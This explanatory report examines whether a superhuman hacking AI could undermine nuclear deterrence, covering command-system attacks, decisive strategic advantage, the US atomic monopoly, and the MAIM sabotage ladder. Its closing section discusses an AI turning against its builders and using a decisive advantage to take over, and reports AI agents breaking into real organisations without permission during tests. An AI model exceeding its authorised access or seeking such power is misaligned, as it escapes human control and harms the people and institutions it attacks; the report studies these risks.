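The same confusion can arise on the ground. China's DF-26 missile can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead. Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear* quotes Acton as pointing out that the United States might hunt for conventional DF-26s and destroy nuclear ones by mistake.

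Hacking adds to the problem because spying and sabotage begin in much the same way. An operator who finds an intruder in a warning satellite's control station may not be able to tell whether the intruder is collecting information or preparing to shut the satellite down. An AI that broke into hundreds of military networks in search of intelligence could easily get into one that also served nuclear forces, even if the AI's owner did not intend to threaten them. Destroying a warning satellite would be more obvious, but the victim would still have to guess the motive.

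### What governments have said

The United States and China have committed to human control over nuclear decisions, and Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed this together in November 2024. Russia's position is less clear. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators in March 2025 that AI would "enable and accelerate human decision-making".

These commitments leave a lot open. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, describes a growing international consensus that machines should not replace human judgement in launching nuclear weapons, but notes that there are no agreed definitions or ways to enforce it. Herbert Lin of Stanford University says it is often unclear whether a promise to keep people "in the loop" also covers the analysis of warning data. A president could make the final decision and still rely on an AI's mistaken report of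 an attack. The Irregular Warfare Center says the Trump administration's AI Action Plan does not address how AI policy applies to nuclear command. A Biden-era declaration on military AI remains in place but seems to get little attention.

Governments have been more explicit about attacks on their command systems. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said the United States might consider using nuclear weapons after a serious non-nuclear attack on its nuclear command or warning systems. Russia's published policy, revised in 2024, allows nuclear use after actions against critical sites that would disrupt its nuclear forces' ability to respond. Neither document says how severe a cyberattack would have to be to meet these conditions.

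No treaty specifically bans breaking into another country's nuclear command system, and Gartzke and Lindsay doubt that anyone could verify such a ban. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, prohibited each side from interfering with the satellites that the other used to check compliance, but it expired in February 2026. A 1971 agreement with no expiry date still requires Washington and Moscow to tell each other at once if they detect interference with their missile-warning systems that could lead to nuclear war, but China is not a party to it.

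## Whether the first state to have such an AI would keep its lead

Even if a state broke its rivals' codes and disabled their satellites, nuclear weapons would limit what it could force them to do. Some writers think a large enough lead in AI would overcome that limit, because the AI could design better sensors and missile defences, as well as weapons nobody has thought of yet. The state would need to stay ahead long enough to build them.

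### The case for a decisive advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace (2014) defines it in *Superintelligence 7*, part of a reading guide to the book, as technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". Bostrom observes that in past technology races the runner-up was often a few months to a few years behind. The United States, for example, launched its first satellite less than four months after the Soviet Union. He argues that a gap like this would matter much more if AI were improving very fast.

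Suppose two AI projects improve at the same rate, with one six months behind the other. The leader is 1.4 times as capable if ability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the leader could complete tasks about 2.4 times as long, which is a useful lead but far too small for world domination. Bostrom's conclusion therefore depends on AI improving much faster than it has so far.

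Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of *Situational Awareness*, that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, because he expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He estimates that the coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000.

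The comparison leaves out that Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and that the coalition already owned its tanks and aircraft and spent more than five months moving them into position. The political scientist Stephen Biddle has also argued that Iraqi mistakes, such as poorly prepared positions, made the coalition's technology far more effective. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to build the new weapons quickly, though he concedes there may be many frictions. He adds that a lead of only months might be enough if superhuman hacking could "shut down pre-superintelligence militaries", but he offers no evidence that it could.

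Hendrycks and colleagues divide possible "superweapons" into two groups. Weapons in the first group, such as a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, would let a state subdue its rivals in most conflicts but leave the rivals' nuclear deterrents intact. Weapons in the second group, such as sensors that find submarines, would give their owner a "strategic monopoly". So even these supporters of the claim don't expect hacking alone to overcome nuclear deterrence.

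Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND told a US Senate subcommittee that a "wonder weapon" might emerge suddenly (Mitre, 2025, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*). His example is a "splendid first cyber strike", which would leave the victim unable to retaliate with its own cyber attack. He says this could upset the military balance "in key theaters", a much smaller claim than world domination.

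| Text | What a cyber attack could do | Codes and satellites | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Shut down armed forces that lack superintelligence | Not discussed | The Gulf War |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Destroy critical infrastructure | Not on their list of superweapons | A list of possibilities, with little detail on each |
| Mitre | Prevent retaliation by cyber attack | Not discussed | A hypothetical AI equal to a million expert programmers |

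The case for lasting dominance therefore depends much less on broken codes or disabled satellites than on AI speeding up military technology in general.

### How technology has changed the balance of power

Pruet and colleagues argue that general technologies have often mattered more than particular weapons, and they give the marine chronometer as one example. This clock let sailors work out their longitude, which helped European navies reach countries that had been safe from them. But the effect was slow. John Harrison's chronometer passed its first sea trial in the early 1760s, and the Royal Navy took about 60 more years to supply chronometers to most of its ships.

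Armed forces also have to learn to use the technology they get. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that even a feast is no use to someone whose "jaw is wired shut". Mitre similarly cites research which found that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it first.

AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that new technologies usually spread before a small group can use them to dominate everyone else. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. One reader objected that the team would only have to overpower the world's armies, but Christiano answered that even a thousandfold increase in productivity would leave the team smaller than those armies.

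A great power starts from a much stronger position. A country with 15 percent of the world's economic output would need less than a sixfold rise in productivity to match the rest of the world combined. Such a rise would require an AI that improved most kinds of work, including building things, so a codebreaking AI would not produce it.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a state with superintelligence to the Conquistadors who defeated the Aztecs. Readers of Grace's guide disagreed about this example. A few hundred Spaniards helped overthrow an empire, but they took its ruler hostage, recruited many local allies and brought diseases to which the population had no immunity. A state that broke its rivals' codes might likewise need allies or luck to conquer them, and other states might instead join forces against it.

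The slow spread of past technologies may be a poor guide if AI speeds up science. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) uses historical cases to argue that a state could gain a decisive advantage even if AI improved gradually. If technology advanced ten times faster, for instance, a three-year lead would equal 30 years of progress at today's rate. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI making research on detecting submarines ten times faster by 2030. By the time the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines began its first patrol, detection science would be 50 years beyond what the submarine's designers expected by the end of its service.

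Nobody knows how much AI will speed up science. Pruet and colleagues contrast the goal of Microsoft's chief executive, to fit 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25, with a warning from Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI could slow science by making good predictions from wrong theories. Even if AI does speed up research, the time it takes to build a fleet and train its crews doesn't shrink by the same factor.

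Nuclear weapons are the best counterexample to the idea that power shifts slowly. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, an online discussion, argues that no other technology made such a sharp jump, because nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical explosives, with nothing in between. Only one country had nuclear weapons for the first four years.

### The American atomic monopoly

The United States had far fewer atomic bombs than most people assumed. It had components for about 9 in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. A team of 39 people needed more than two days to assemble a bomb, and in 1948 only about 30 American bombers could carry one.

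Some people wanted to use the US nuclear monopoly before it ended. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* says there was serious discussion of building up the arsenal and then threatening the Soviet Union with it. According to *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, the mathematician John von Neumann favoured a preventive war because he expected Soviet spies to have obtained much of the bomb's design and thought war would be inevitable once the Soviet Union had the bomb.

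The United States gained little that anyone can prove from its monopoly on the atomic bomb. Soviet troops left northern Iran in 1946, and President Truman later claimed to have sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June Stalin blockaded West Berlin. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but they could not carry atomic bombs. Stalin lifted the blockade after eleven months, during which an airlift had kept the city supplied. The bomb may have deterred Stalin from attacking western Europe, but he may never have intended to.

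American planners doubted that they could win a war with the bomb alone. In May 1949 a committee led by Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon examined a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but would not by itself force the Soviet Union to surrender or stop its army from invading western Europe. The Soviet Union had survived worse losses in 1941 and 1942. The United States had cut its armed forces from about 12 million people to about 1.5 million, and few Americans wanted another war.

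On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, about four years earlier than the CIA had considered most likely. The design was largely a copy of an American one that spies such as Klaus Fuchs had passed to the Soviets.

### Where the comparison with the bomb fails

Each atomic bomb needed plutonium or enriched uranium, which took months to produce, and the United States took two years to go from 9 bombs to 50. Software is easy to copy, so a state that developed a superhuman hacking AI could quickly run as many copies as it had computer chips for. But a rival that stole the software could copy it too, whereas the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and make its own plutonium after it stole the bomb's design.

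A nuclear test is also hard to hide. According to the Modern War Institute, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive samples on paper filters after the Soviet test. Breaking a cipher releases no such material, so a rival might learn of it only from a spy, from a suspicious run of defeats or by finding the same method itself.

Some discoveries in cryptography have stayed secret for more than a decade. Clifford Cocks of GCHQ devised a scheme equivalent to RSA in 1973, four years before Rivest, Shamir and Adleman introduced theirs, and GCHQ did not reveal this until 1997. In 1974 researchers at IBM discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack symmetric ciphers by studying how small changes to a message affect its encrypted form. The NSA already knew about the technique and asked IBM to keep it secret, and nobody published it until about 1990. But few people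 outside governments worked on cryptography in the 1970s, and a discovery made today would have to stay hidden from thousands of researchers and their AI models.

The need for secrecy also makes a broken cipher a poorer means of coercion than the bomb, whose power everyone knew in 1945.

### How long a lead might last

Leads in AI were short in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic separately disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis on the same day, and in December both reported new weaknesses in internet cryptography. A researcher matched Google's secret quantum circuit within about three months. Peter Haigh of the NCSC estimated that models anyone can download were four to six months behind the leading ones. One of these downloadable models, GLM-5.2, broke a range of weak ciphers on CryptanalysisBench similar to that broken by the leading American models.

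The best examples of simultaneous discovery come from American companies with similar methods and large supplies of chips, so they are weak evidence of how far behind a Chinese laboratory would be. A government could also keep its best model secret, and public comparisons would then understate its lead.

Theft could end a lead within days. A thief with access to a two-terabyte model could copy it over a 100-megabit connection in less than two days. Stealing the ideas behind it could be even quicker, since Aschenbrenner thinks someone could explain the main ones in an hour-long call. Hendrycks and colleagues say that an unknown flaw in an iPhone or in the messaging app Slack would be enough to spy on most AI companies. But a thief with a tenth as many chips could run only a tenth as many copies, so the victim's AI could still do more work.

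| Event | Likely time | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A rival laboratory finds the same result | Hours to months | Discoveries in 2026 |
| A model anyone can download catches up | Four to six months | Haigh's estimate |
| The finder reads recorded messages | From the first day, if the attack is fast enough | The recordings already exist |
| Armed forces prepare a major attack | Months, if they already have the equipment | The build-up to the Gulf War |
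| Victims replace the broken encryption everywhere | 10 to 20 years | NIST's estimate for past changes |

A state could be the only one reading certain encrypted messages for a few months, which is long enough to learn a great deal but not to build a new fleet. Once its rival found the same way to break the encryption, each could attack the other's old equipment for years. The rival could also start protecting its most important communication links as soon as it knew about the weakness.

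The first state's lead could last. If its AI finds a serious new weakness every month and the rival's AI finds each one six months later, the first state will always know of about six that the rival has not yet found. This would give it a lasting advantage in spying and hacking. The advantage would be decisive only if one of those weaknesses let it disable something the rival could not do without, such as its nuclear forces.

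### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it gets that far ahead, and that the threat of sabotage will discourage it from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Rivals would have reason to act because they would be in danger whether the state controlled a superintelligence or lost control of it.

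They expect the sabotage to escalate through these stages:

1. Spies find out what the project is doing.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly interfere with its training, so that the finished AI performs badly.
3. Hackers openly attack the datacentres or their power supply.
4. Armed forces bomb the datacentres.
5. The rival threatens or attacks targets that have nothing to do with AI.

A project to build such an AI would be hard to protect. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, an underground datacentre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and could push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees could still damage it. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states agree on what counts as escalation, put datacentres far from cities and allow inspections, perhaps using AI models that reveal only whether a project complies.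 TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* adds that the United States would have to make clear to rivals how it regards destabilising projects.

Sabotage could erase a state's lead without stopping its project for good, because a six-month delay would be enough to erase a six-month lead. Nobody knows whether Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme by more than a few months.

However, the rival can only sabotage a project it knows about. Large datacentres are easy to see, but the attack on HAWK took about 60 hours and cost $100,000 on a model that Anthropic already had. A government could search for ways to break ciphers in a small part of a datacentre while the rest ran ordinary services. The Modern War Institute doubts that states can even judge how close a rival is to superintelligence, citing the surprise over the Chinese company DeepSeek. MAIM might therefore discourage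 a huge, visible effort to build superintelligence without preventing a secret effort to break encryption.

Inspections might help, but military and civilian AI are often the same. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and commercial secrets. They suggest instead that leading states and companies form a "cartel" and agree to make military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, for example by running it on separate hardware. Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that a victim may not know who carried out a covert attack. The victim's threats to retaliate would then deter few attackers, and it might retaliate against the wrong country.

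Pruet and colleagues argue that a state that has fallen behind has little reason to sabotage its rival's AI if the AI is improving gradually, but a strong reason if it expects a sudden jump. The threat of sabotage is therefore more believable when the state expects a jump. Suppose such a state expects 20 units of harm from attacking, including retaliation. If it expects 5 units from waiting, it should wait. If it sees a 30 percent chance that the rival will soon dominate it, and counts that as 100 units of harm, the expected harm from waiting is 30, and a reliable attack looks better. But if the attack has only an even chance of working, the expected harm from attacking is 20 plus half of 30, or 35, so it should still wait.

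States' beliefs about their rivals' capabilities could matter more than the facts. Mueller notes that a state might attack because it feared a disarming strike, even if such a strike was technically impossible. Sarah Kreps thinks a fast, open race might be safer than years of uncertainty about who is ahead. Miles Brundage disagrees, because competition already pushes companies to neglect safety and security. An AI with superhuman hacking ability would complicate MAIM further, because the leading state could use it to protect its own datacentres and sabotage its rivals'. That state might then be the only one able to carry out MAIM's threat of sabotage.

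### Companies, non-state groups and AI itself

Companies, not governments, announced most of the AI results described in earlier sections. Pruet and colleagues think private spending on AI may exceed the military research budget of nearly every country. A company that broke RSA would have no army to exploit it, and its government could take control of the discovery. Christiano thinks a government is more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than the firm is to start seizing other people's. The company could also warn everyone and help repair the damage, and it would lose less by doing so than a spy agency would. But companies can affect wars without an army. The limits on Ukraine's Starshield connections disrupted military operations within a day, whoever ordered them.

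A terrorist or criminal group could do great harm without dominating anyone, by shutting down a power grid or a commercial satellite network for a few days, and it might have no territory to retaliate against. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want to keep the most dangerous models and the chips that run them away from such groups, much as governments restrict enriched uranium. James Fearon, writing in the same collection as Mueller, considers the spread of dangerous weapons to individuals and small groups a greater threat than a change in the nuclear balance. Mitre cautions that knowing how to build a weapon is not the same as building one. That gap offers less protection against hacking, because an AI may be able to do the hacking itself.

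The AI might also act against the state that built it. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that there is then no benefit in being first, because present methods do not produce AI that reliably does what its operators intend. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials who feared losing a race might accept a more than 10 percent chance of losing control of the AI. They report that the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

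Grace reports that Bostrom thinks an AI with a decisive advantage would be more likely than a group of people to use it. Fear of failure, moral objections and disagreement among officials can restrain a government, and may have restrained the United States in the 1940s, but an AI might face none of these restraints. Nuclear deterrence would also do little to stop an AI, because it has no cities to lose and its datacentres might be in the country it was attacking. Several AI agents have already broken into real organisations without permission during tests, though none came close to taking over armed forces.
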